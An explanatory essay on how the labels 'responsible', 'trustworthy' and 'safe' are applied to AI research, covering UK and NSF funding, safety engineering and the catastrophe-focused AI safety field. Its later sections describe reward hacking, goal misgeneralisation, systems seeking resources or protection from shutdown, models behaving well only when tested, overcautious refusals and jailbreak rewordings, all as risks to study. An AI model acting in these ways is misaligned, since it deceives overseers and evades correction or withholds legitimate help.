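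Most of the British projects follow the distinction in what they study. DAISY built a machine under the label "trustworthy". RAi UK, under the label "responsible", gave nearly £3.5 million to PROBabLE Futures, in which Marion Oswald of Northumbria University studies the uncertainties of AI in law enforcement. In a press release distributed by Public (2024), she warned that these tools take data from one part of the system and can change lives in another. For example, a risk score that police officers regard as a rough guess may reach a court where nobody knows how uncertain it is. Her team is developing a framework for the people who handle such results. More recent projects on RAi UK's website include lessons on generative AI for Scottish schools and a "responsible evaluation" of software that writes up clinical conversations, where "responsible" describes the evaluators.

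The distinction does not fit perfectly. TAS had a node for governance and regulation, which is mainly a matter of human conduct. Some project titles also blur the distinction. In *AI & Taking Responsibility*, a podcast episode with three of the TAS project leaders, Riley introduces Lars Kunze's "Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems" and Shannon Vallor's "Making Systems Answer". Kunze's title can be read as keeping the two adjectives distinct, but Vallor's, taken literally, means that the machine must answer. Vallor is also an author of the BRAID study, so that study's history of the label was written partly by a participant.

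Official language mixes "responsible" and "trustworthy" more freely. A copy of the 2022 call on fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, describes approaches to AI that are "secure, safe, reliable" and then calls them responsible and trustworthy, using both words for properties of technology. UKRI later named a call for businesses "Accelerating trustworthy AI" and headlined its news story "£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI". The 21 projects included work on medical imaging and on language models for customer service. Many of the projects were not studies of conduct, so the word "responsible" is not a reliable way to find such studies.

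RAi UK's white paper *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which came out of its partnership with the European Trustworthy AI Association, has "trustworthy" in its title instead of RAi UK's own "responsible". The text uses both words, describing projects to build responsible AI and, in the next sentence, tools that make AI trustworthy by design. It does, however, usefully distinguish trustworthiness from trust. People may trust a system in one setting and not in another, depending on how well they understand its limits, and they may trust it more or less than it deserves.

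### A review of the definitions

This mixing is also common in academic papers. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, looked for an agreed definition of "responsible AI". In December 2021 they searched four databases for papers from 2020 and 2021 that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "privacy", and a word beginning with "ethic", "explain" or "trust". They kept 254 papers from the 10,313 records returned, and only five explicitly set out what "responsible AI" includes.

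They found that authors often used "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI", and they treated "human-centred AI" as a similar expression. They then collected the terms that define each of the four labels. Eight terms, 24% of the total, defined all four: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency.

This percentage depends heavily on the method. The search did not include the word "responsible", so it could miss papers that used only that label. It also required a word for privacy, so privacy was likely to be among the shared terms. The screening removed papers on AI in robotics, autonomous driving and cybersecurity, which would have excluded much of the TAS research. The set for "human-centred AI" came from a single source, and a term absent from that source could not count as shared by all four labels, however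 often it appeared elsewhere. The exclusions that Göllner and colleagues report should leave 3,720 papers, and they do not explain how they reduced these to 254.

Even at face value, 24% means that about three-quarters of the terms were not shared by all four labels. The review is good evidence that authors swap the labels, but weak evidence that the labels mean the same thing. Its proposed definition adds to the confusion. It begins by saying that responsible AI "ensures users' trust", which treats responsibility as a property of the system, when it was supposed to be about the conduct of the system's makers.

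### Whether the labels mislead the public

If specialists confuse systems with people, the public may do so too. In 2024, philosophers argued against putting any word that describes a moral agent, such as "responsible", "trustworthy", "ethical" or "caring", in front of "AI". Metzinger had objected that a machine cannot be trustworthy, while the newer argument is about what happens when people think it can be. Most people will see the label but not the policy behind it, and some may conclude that the machine itself bears responsibility.

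Suppose a benefits office buys "responsible AI" and the software wrongly stops a disabled man's payments. If he blames the software, he may never complain to the officials who bought it or the company that sold it, and they will have less reason to correct it. The company also learns that it benefits from winning users' trust, perhaps by giving the software a friendly human voice, which can be cheaper than making it accurate. If the man dropped his guard because he trusted the software, he may feel betrayed as well as inconvenienced when it fails. He would not have felt betrayed if he had regarded it as a tool.

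The proposed remedy is to call systems reliable, safe, explainable or interpretable, and sustainable, and to keep moral words for people and institutions, who should be "responsible about AI". An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 comes close to this in its title, where "trustworthy" describes how people develop and use AI, but the text of the order refers to "trustworthy AI systems" four times.

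The evidence that labels have this effect is weak. Proponents concede that the worry is speculative and that nobody had tested the two phrases. They rely on related findings, such as that people tend to trust machines more when they have human features, and that participants in a joint task with a robot felt less responsible for bad results the more human they considered it. Neither finding concerns the name of a policy. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving two groups accounts of a failure that are identical except for the label, and asking whom they blame.

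Some philosophers also reject the premise. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend an account on which AI itself can be trustworthy. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, finds some prominent arguments against trust in non-agents indecisive and adds that a narrow concept of trust limits people's ability to distrust non-agents. A woman who says she distrusts a face-recognition camera seems to be making a sensible remark, which counts against any theory that implies she is mistaken.

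The rewording is a reasonable precaution for documents addressed to the public, since the change is easy to make when a government is choosing a name for the first time. The case for renaming a research programme is weaker, because its readers are mostly specialists and its name is already in grant agreements and partnerships. "Reliable AI" would also be a poor description of PROBabLE Futures, because the project studies how the police and courts use uncertain results.

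### How funders and peers read it

A funder in Britain who sees "responsible AI" can expect a team from several disciplines with partners outside the university, since both UKRI and RAi UK asked for this in their calls. The funder may also hope for economic benefits. According to the 2022 call, responsible and trustworthy approaches would give the UK a competitive advantage, and one of the projects UKRI added in 2024 was about productivity. A group that thinks some uses of AI should not go ahead can apply under this label, but the programme may be better suited to research on how to adopt AI than on whether to adopt it.

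Peers are more likely to know the label's corporate history and to suspect ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to cover for unchanged conduct. The suspicion has some basis. A 2021 study by Paul de Laat, cited by Tollon and Vallor, found that only half of 24 large technology companies with AI guidelines had taken any concrete steps to put them into practice. In 2023 Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team but kept an Office of Responsible AI. The same year, Meta moved most of its responsible AI staff to its generative AI product team.

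A publicly funded programme does not share those commercial motives, but its partnerships may still raise questions. In June 2025, RAi UK announced that it was joining Partnership on AI, according to its *UK Research and Innovation Partners Deliver UK AI Research Symposium*. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice. Joining it does not imply bad faith, since researchers who want to change how companies behave have to talk to them.

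A group can answer the suspicion with evidence about its conduct, such as who had the authority to stop a system's release, whether anyone ever used that authority, and what happened to people the system harmed. Technical results cannot replace this evidence. *A Mulching Proposal*, a 2019 satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, illustrates this with an imaginary system that selects old people to be turned into food, and continues to do so after its designers improve its fairness, accountability and transparency.

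## Safety as engineering in an NSF grant programme

Groups that call their work responsible AI should give readers evidence about people, while groups that call their work safe, in the older engineering sense, should give evidence about a whole system, including the machine, its operators and the place where they use it.

Aerospace engineers developed system safety, one approach to safety engineering, in the 1950s for the intercontinental missiles the US was building, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, an MIT professor of aeronautics and one of the field's best-known writers. Civil aviation has a particularly good safety record. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee's report for the National Academies, the risk on commercial jets in 2022 was so low that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal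 accident.

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a grant programme to bring this kind of assurance to machine learning. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money and listed its grant under the risks of advanced AI.

### The steps of safety engineering

Leveson uses automated train doors to show how safety requirements can conflict, and the same example can illustrate the usual steps of safety engineering. Engineers first define the system and its setting. The system includes the motors and software as well as the driver, the platforms and the passengers who lean on the doors. The setting includes which stations the train serves and how crowded it gets.

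The engineers then list hazards, such as doors that open between stations or stay shut during a fire. They therefore require the doors to open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but also to open anywhere in an emergency. They have to resolve this conflict before anyone writes the software.

For each hazard, they work backwards to possible causes. A broken sensor might report that a moving train has stopped, or a maintenance worker might forget to reconnect a lock. Management can also be a cause. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until a crew member had closed them, but he had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. Nobody can list every cause, but some safeguards work without a complete list. Dulac, Marais and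 Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having predicted everything that might sink it.

The next step is to set the acceptable level of risk. Engineers combine a harm's likely frequency and severity, then compare the result with what society will tolerate in that context. People may tolerate more risk in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft carrying paying passengers. Dulac and colleagues argue that engineers can inform this decision but cannot settle it, because it involves moral and political questions.

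Finally, the engineers gather evidence from analysis, simulation and tests, and use it to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. Many industries call the written argument a safety case. For the train doors, the engineers might claim that a mechanical lock blocks the motors until the wheels stop, report tests of the lock, and explain why nobody can disable it while the train is moving. A regulator can challenge any part of the argument.

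### Reliable parts and safe systems

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other.

Her example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced a spurious signal, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash, because the fault was in how the designers had combined them.

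A system with unreliable parts can also be safe if engineers design it to fail into a safe state. For example, a railway signal can be designed to turn red whenever its circuit breaks. A circuit that breaks once a week will then delay trains every week, but it will not send one train into the path of another.

A university laboratory that measures an image model's accuracy is therefore evaluating only one part of a car or a hospital's diagnostic process. A model that misses some pedestrians may be acceptable in a slow vehicle with radar and good brakes, while a more accurate model could be dangerous in a vehicle whose braking software ignores its warnings.

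### Three million hours without a failure

Engineers often want to know how much testing would support a claim that failures are rare. Suppose a system has completed *n* independent trials without failing. If its chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

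Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 300 trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20.

Showing fewer than one failure per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure. The calculation treats each hour as a trial and sets 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, to one in a million. One vehicle running day and night would take about 342 years to complete those hours, and a fleet of 100 would take nearly three and a half. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

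The result also holds only if the test hours resemble the hours of real use and the system stays the same. Three million hours on dry motorways would provide little evidence of how safe the system is in snow. If developers retrain the model halfway through, they can no longer simply add the earlier hours to the later ones.

Engineers of conventional systems avoid some of this testing because they can also get evidence by writing a specification, checking the design against it and reading the code. Learned components offer less of this evidence, according to the National Academies committee. Their specification is in effect a set of training examples, which may not cover the situations that matter. Their predictions are statistical, so even a model with no errors on its training data may make errors on new data. Existing methods have trouble recognising an input unlike anything in the training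 data, and engineers cannot find gaps by inspecting a model's millions or billions of parameters. Adversarial inputs are a further difficulty.

The committee illustrates the gap by comparing the best image model it cites, which correctly classified 97 per cent of the photographs in a standard benchmark, with a common target for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts errors per photograph, engineers often state the second per hour of operation, and a wrong label does not always cause harm. But the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units.

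Adding sensors could reduce missed obstacles, but the sensors' misses would probably be related, since heavy snow can impair several at once. If the misses were unrelated, a camera and a radar that each missed 3 obstacles in 100 would both miss the same obstacle 9 times in 10,000, and it would take six such sensors to get below one in a billion. Dulac and colleagues rank duplicate parts and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. In 1966, a piece of metal added as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

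The National Academies committee also suggests that a learned component could report its uncertainty, so that a car could slow down when its camera model's uncertainty was high. This would help only if the reports were accurate, and making them accurate is still a research problem. For some uses, the conclusion is not to use AI. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* calls AI "unassurable" and rules it out for the command and control of nuclear weapons.

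### What NSF asked proposers to show

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is one that contains machine-learning components. NSF planned to spend $20 million. Researchers could request up to $800,000 for a smaller "Foundation" project or up to $1.5 million for a "Synergy" project, which had to include experiments on an actual system.

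Every proposal needed four sections, and NSF returned any that lacked one without review. A team that wanted to study a campus shuttle bus with a learned pedestrian detector might have filled them in like this:

- Components: the team describes the detector and explains why the bus needs a learned model.
- Rationale: the team says in plain language what safety means for the bus as a whole, perhaps that it never exceeds walking pace within three metres of a person, and explains why this matters.
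- Safety Plan: the team states its assumptions, such as daylight and dry roads, and offers an automated or partly automated way to establish how far the safety property holds.
- Validation: the team plans to check its method through simulation, prototypes and a real bus, which may be a scaled-down one.

These sections correspond to several steps of safety engineering, but none of them requires a list of hazards or a level of acceptable risk. A team could therefore prove a property of its bus and give only a short argument that the property prevents injuries. The omission is understandable because NSF was funding general methods, not certifying buses. However, the Mars Polar Lander shows what can happen when each part meets a precise requirement and nobody checks the whole system.

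NSF accepted that it might be impossible to verify a learned component for every possible input. It suggested using evidence from systematically generated data that reflected realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions. With such data, a team can do much less testing. Suppose a bus can fail dangerously only when someone steps out from behind a parked car, and this happens once in 1,000 hours. To fail less than once per million hours, the bus must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 of these encounters. By the same calculation as before, about 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure would support the claim that it meets this target, compared with three million hours of ordinary driving. But this holds only if the simulator is faithful and the team has found every dangerous situation.

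NSF excluded work that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Work like Madry's would therefore have had trouble qualifying, although both NSF and Open Philanthropy had already funded it.

### Phrases for two kinds of reader

Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned budget. It described the aim as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems, and placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The settings NSF listed included healthcare, criminal justice, vehicles and finance, where machine-learning components were already in use.

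A safety engineer would recognise much of the call. NSF wanted systems in which safety is "ensured with high levels of confidence", and wanted researchers to specify clearly and precisely "end-to-end safety guarantees", which cover the whole system and not just the learned part. NSF would count the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This is close to what a safety case does.

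Some of NSF's other phrases are relevant to concerns about losing control of advanced AI. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that developers must prevent, and repeated the phrase when inviting researchers to a webinar about the call. This is a failure of alignment, like that of the customer-service model rewarded for short conversations. It matters more as systems become more capable, because they can pursue the wrong objective more effectively. NSF also mentioned "reverse-engineering" the internal logic of learned models to find behaviour that external tests would miss. Such methods would interest researchers who fear that an advanced system might behave well only when tested.

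Some of the wording suits both readers. An engineer could reverse-engineer a pedestrian detector and find that it relies on the pavement and fails when a person walks on grass. "Unknown unknowns" could refer to an unmapped roadworks site or to an unexpected ability in a new model. NSF does not identify who wrote which phrase, so the wording cannot prove that the foundation shaped the call.

Open Philanthropy's formal role was limited. It and Good Ventures, a partner foundation, could observe the review process and see unattributed reviews, but NSF made the awards. If Open Philanthropy influenced the research, it was probably through the money and the scope of the programme.

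Open Philanthropy also paid for the National Academies study, whose committee limited "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. The committee regarded this as part of a broader subject called AI safety and did not focus on chatbots. So the foundation was willing to fund work on safety in the engineering sense alone, perhaps because it hoped the methods would prove useful for advanced AI. Some researchers, however, object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

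### The projects NSF chose

The first round funded 11 projects with $10.9 million. Most of the summaries NSF published concern robots, vehicles, power systems or the learning methods that control them. Princeton University planned a supervisor that continuously monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. This would make the whole system safer without requiring the learned part to be perfect.

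The University of Virginia's CRASH project searches for rare but realistic traffic situations in which driving software fails, instead of waiting millions of hours for them to occur, and then improves the software so that the failures do not recur. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, planned stress tests of learning-enabled power systems under rare events. The University of Wisconsin–Madison worked on algorithms that detect data unlike what a model normally receives, which addresses one of the difficulties that the National Academies committee later described.

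Two projects dealt with generative AI. In "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", a Harvard University team promised mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. The title would suit readers concerned with the long-term risks of AI, but the assurances are closer to engineering. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign planned algorithms to verify and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates. In their summary, they also promised to prevent bias, align AI with human values and build public trust, which covers most of what readers might expect from the other labels.

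Others described the awards in their own terms. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, reported that the projects aimed to create "secure" autonomous systems, although NSF had excluded research on adversaries. The University of Pennsylvania's ASSET center describes itself as a center for trustworthy AI. Its announcement, *Faculty from ASSET and GRASP awarded inaugural grants*, began with ChatGPT and doubts about its reliability. According to NSF's summaries, the two projects involving the university were about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and about learning safely in unknown environments.

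Awards from the second round run from October 2024 to September 2027. CPS-VO lists one to Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University, who will test, debug and repair autonomous vehicle software in near-collisions. His method is "white-box" testing, which uses access to the software's internal workings. Another went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who will combine learning methods that use a model of the environment with methods that do not. The abstract for his project repeats parts of NSF's call almost word for word, including its criticism of fixed test sets, and does not show what is distinctive about the research. NSF has since archived the call.

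### What the workshop concluded about chatbots

On 26 February 2025 Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania brought the programme's researchers together with others who study AI at a workshop. Most of the funded researchers came from control theory, work on computers that operate physical equipment, or formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check programs. So the organisers also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), describes safety for chatbot users as no less important than safety for robots but "less well-defined".

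Participants distinguished three kinds of safety. The first concerns the state of the system, such as whether a drone stays clear of the ceiling. The second concerns resistance to adversaries. The third concerns the people who interact with a system, including whether it can explain its behaviour and limits to them. On this third view, a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe. It would not be unsafe on that ground alone under Leveson's definition, though an engineer might well treat the bad reasoning as a possible cause of a future accident.

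A chatbot doesn't fit easily into the first kind because it has no obvious equivalent of a ceiling. Harm often depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. The correct maximum dose of a drug for an adult helps a nurse, but could endanger a child if a parent misread it. Participants agreed that context matters for physical systems too, since a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. But a robot's designer can often limit where it goes, while people ask a general chatbot about almost anything.

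Each kind of evidence also has difficulties. Formal verification, which proves that a system meets a requirement, has worked on networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, where engineers can express the inputs and outputs as numbers. It scales poorly to large models and often cannot handle requirements about meaning, such as "does not mislead a patient", for which nobody has a formula. The participants found that strong mathematical bounds were difficult to achieve in practice for large language models.

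Statistical guarantees are more feasible, but they assume that the inputs in use resemble those in the test. This is a serious limitation for chatbots because some users search for wordings that get past the safeguards. A million ordinary conversations without a harmful answer would give an upper bound of three in a million on the rate of harmful answers in similar conversations, but no useful bound for a user who tries hundreds of rewordings of the same dangerous request. One of the workshop's four groups discussed attacks and defences, which the original programme had excluded. Monitoring a system while it runs is another option, but the right answer is often unavailable at the time.

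Some of the engineering approach does carry over. Participants recommended checking a model's inputs and outputs. They also suggested building models into larger systems that contain the harm from their mistakes, and teaching users to recognise suspect answers. These measures are designed on the assumption that the learned part will sometimes fail, just as a fail-safe signal is designed to cope with faults. The participants also warned that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system less safe. For example, a medical chatbot might refuse to tell a worried parent which symptoms need an ambulance.

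The participants expected companies to give safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into revenue, and they saw this as a reason for governments to fund academic research. They were least certain about AI agents, which can use other software to take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. They asked what "safe" should mean for these systems, how to guarantee it, and whether a guarantee was feasible.

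## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

Many researchers use "AI safety" in a narrower sense than engineers do, to mean research to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, including human extinction. They often study problems they expect in systems that nobody has built yet. This sense is about as old as the phrase itself, but a one-sentence statement brought it to a much larger public in May 2023.

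### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, researches the risks of AI, helps people enter the field and campaigns for action. On 30 May 2023 it published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a sentence in which hundreds of signatories called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained in the preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts took those risks seriously.

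The sentence does not identify a mechanism, a kind of AI system or a policy. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development (Los Angeles Times, 2023). Someone who opposed a pause could still sign the new sentence, which probably helped the organisers win over the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

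Other signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but no leaders from Meta did.

The sentence does not contain the word "safety". Readers connected it with safety through the name of the organisation, which journalists printed next to a warning about extinction, and through the press release, which directed them to the Center's website to learn more about AI safety. Someone new to the subject could reasonably conclude that AI safety was the study of how to avoid extinction.

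In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence as well. But the organisers had extinction particularly in mind. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring existential risk from AI into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public will discuss seriously.

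It is hard to tell how much effect the statement had, because ChatGPT had made AI a public subject only six months before. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests that the gravity of such extreme events has helped make "AI safety" a prominent and broad term in international debate. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a company that says its product might end humanity is also saying that the product is powerful. That suspicion is fair for the executives who signed, but it does not explain why professors with nothing to sell also signed.

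### Accidents and existential safety

The best-known earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was about accidents. Dario Amodei and five colleagues published it in 2016. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and they proposed five research problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
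- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the owner cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from a few checks.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

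Amodei and his colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Seven years later, Amodei signed the sentence about extinction. Some of the accident problems he and his colleagues listed can also be read as extreme scenarios. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects negative side effects with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense, and scalable oversight with supervising a superintelligence.

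Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, called the narrower aim of avoiding human extinction "existential safety". They chose extinction over global catastrophes in general because it is relatively concrete and because most people agree that it matters. They also distinguished existential safety from ordinary AI safety. In their view, the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but solutions to their safety problems might carry over to more powerful systems. A technique that worked in 2020 but failed later could even make things worse by giving people a false sense of security. Ethical problems such as unfairness could also become matters of existential safety if AI gained much more influence globally.

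Critch and Krueger used a short calculation to argue that nature is an unlikely cause of extinction in this century. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in *n* equal periods:

chance in the next period = 1 / (*n* + 2)

Humanity has survived the past 100 centuries, so the rule gives 1/102, or just under 1%. They concluded that if humanity did go extinct, human activity would very probably be the cause. The estimate is crude, because counting all of the roughly 3,000 centuries that modern humans have existed would lower it to about 0.03%. The calculation also doesn't estimate the danger from AI, which has no comparable record.

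"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) calls an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. Such a system would not need human-level intelligence. It could cause a disaster if its developers failed to recognise its power or misalignment, if rival developers did not coordinate, or if someone released it on purpose. The paper's research agenda therefore covers social conditions, such as unsafe races between developers, as well as technical faults.

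Critch and Krueger did not claim that extinction was likely, or that preventing it should override other moral aims. The signatories of the 2023 statement went further and said that preventing extinction should be a global priority. If the organisers had used the term "existential safety", the public might have more easily distinguished this aim from the safety of cars and medical software.

Even researchers who define safety as preventing catastrophe disagree about what counts as one. Some definitions set the threshold at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI. A disaster of that size would fall far short of human extinction, and it could also have a cause unrelated to AI, such as a dam failure.

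### Why catastrophe became a separate research aim

The usual argument begins with the claim that as AI systems become more capable, developers are likely to give them longer tasks with less supervision, and the systems will act more like agents that pursue goals over time.

These goals may differ from what the developers intended. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an AI system that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The system earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing.

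In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn it in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a game in which a character had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end.

Neither game hurt anyone, but a theoretical claim called instrumental convergence makes the argument more serious. The claim is that agents with very different goals would have reasons to acquire the same things, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore compete with people for resources.

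Finally, human oversight may fail to catch the problem. Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. That method stops working when people can no longer judge the answers. For instance, if a system writes a million lines of software, no supervisor may be able to tell whether the code contains a hidden fault. A system that behaved well only while people were testing it would be even harder to supervise.

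Each step is open to doubt. Developers may choose to keep systems on short tasks, the examples of wrong goals come mostly from simple environments, and improved oversight may keep pace. But if the steps hold, the aim differs from the usual one in engineering. Investigators of a ferry disaster can publish recommendations for other ferries, but no one would be left to investigate an extinction. And no one can collect three million hours of safe operation from a system that does not exist yet.

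### The work this aim favours

Scalable oversight, one of the five problems of 2016, now includes methods for supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. In one method, debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have assessed the answer alone judges which system won.

Researchers need to test such methods before relying on them. In a test called sandwiching, they choose a subject on which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert. For example, a person without medical training might use a chatbot to answer medical questions, and a doctor would then mark the answers. If the supervisor gets reliable answers using the method, researchers have some reason to hope that it will also work where no expert exists.

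Interpretability research, which tries to make a model's internal workings understandable to people, appeals to those who fear that models will deceive us. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also list corrigibility, which concerns systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, or design controls to limit the damage from a model with bad aims.

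Published research does not closely match these worries. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. They defined safety narrowly, as research on highly capable systems and their misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risks. Of the 2,182 papers that met this definition, 72% were mainly about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk.

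The 1.3% figure understates the field's interest in catastrophe. Each paper could have only one main topic, so an interpretability paper aimed at detecting deception might count only as interpretability. The sample also leaves out reports from companies and independent institutes, which publish much of the research on dangerous abilities. Still, most university groups with this label seem to work on methods that are just as useful for preventing smaller harms.

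### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think neither catastrophe nor engineering should define the field. Their definition includes both studies of biased hiring software and studies of whether machines would seek power.

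The definition is broad, but it leaves out some research on AI. Some researchers ask whether a government has the right to let software make certain decisions, even if it makes them well, which is a question of legitimacy rather than harm. Others study how to compensate people whom AI has harmed, which is a question of justice, or how AI could improve political representation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini next distinguish the concept people profess from the one they apply. Philosophers call these the manifest and operative concepts. If a school describes a prize as an award for the best all-round pupil but gives it to an athlete every year, the manifest concept is all-round merit and the operative concept is athletic ability.

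Much of the field says it accepts something like the Safety Conception. Amodei and colleagues wrote about unintended harm without setting a minimum severity, and the US AI Safety Institute spoke of the risks of advanced AI in general. But when researchers and organisations explain why the field exists, they often limit safety to preventing catastrophe. The main reason given on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, is that misaligned powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers described "the AI safety problem" as a threat to human survival or a cause of permanent disempowerment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower view the Catastrophic Conception.

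This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of it consists of definitions and mission statements. If a concept guides people's work, it should show in what they do, such as which papers they reject. Co-authorship is closer to that kind of evidence. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the collaborations they measured at major conferences were between researchers on the same side of the divide between safety and ethics. However, they classified the papers partly by keywords, and researchers may also work with people they already know.

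Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second objection is to the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. If this meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, it would be the same as the Safety Conception. If it also required engineering methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis, it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training.

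Harding and Kirk-Giannini decide among the three conceptions by asking what a concept of AI safety is for. They say it should explain why the central research programmes belong together and help to reduce harm.

On the first purpose, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception leaves out too much. Research on adversarial robustness or interpretability mostly uses existing models and may have nothing to do with extinction. The same cause can also produce small and large harms. A language model can write both hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from texts containing both. A definition that counts only the bomb instructions would separate two problems that researchers could study together. The Engineering Conception also falls short, because engineering methods are poorly suited to abstract questions about what an intelligent agent would want.

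On the second purpose, they compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much they are likely to reduce any harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third communities would rule out some useful projects without considering their merits and ignore some useful experts.

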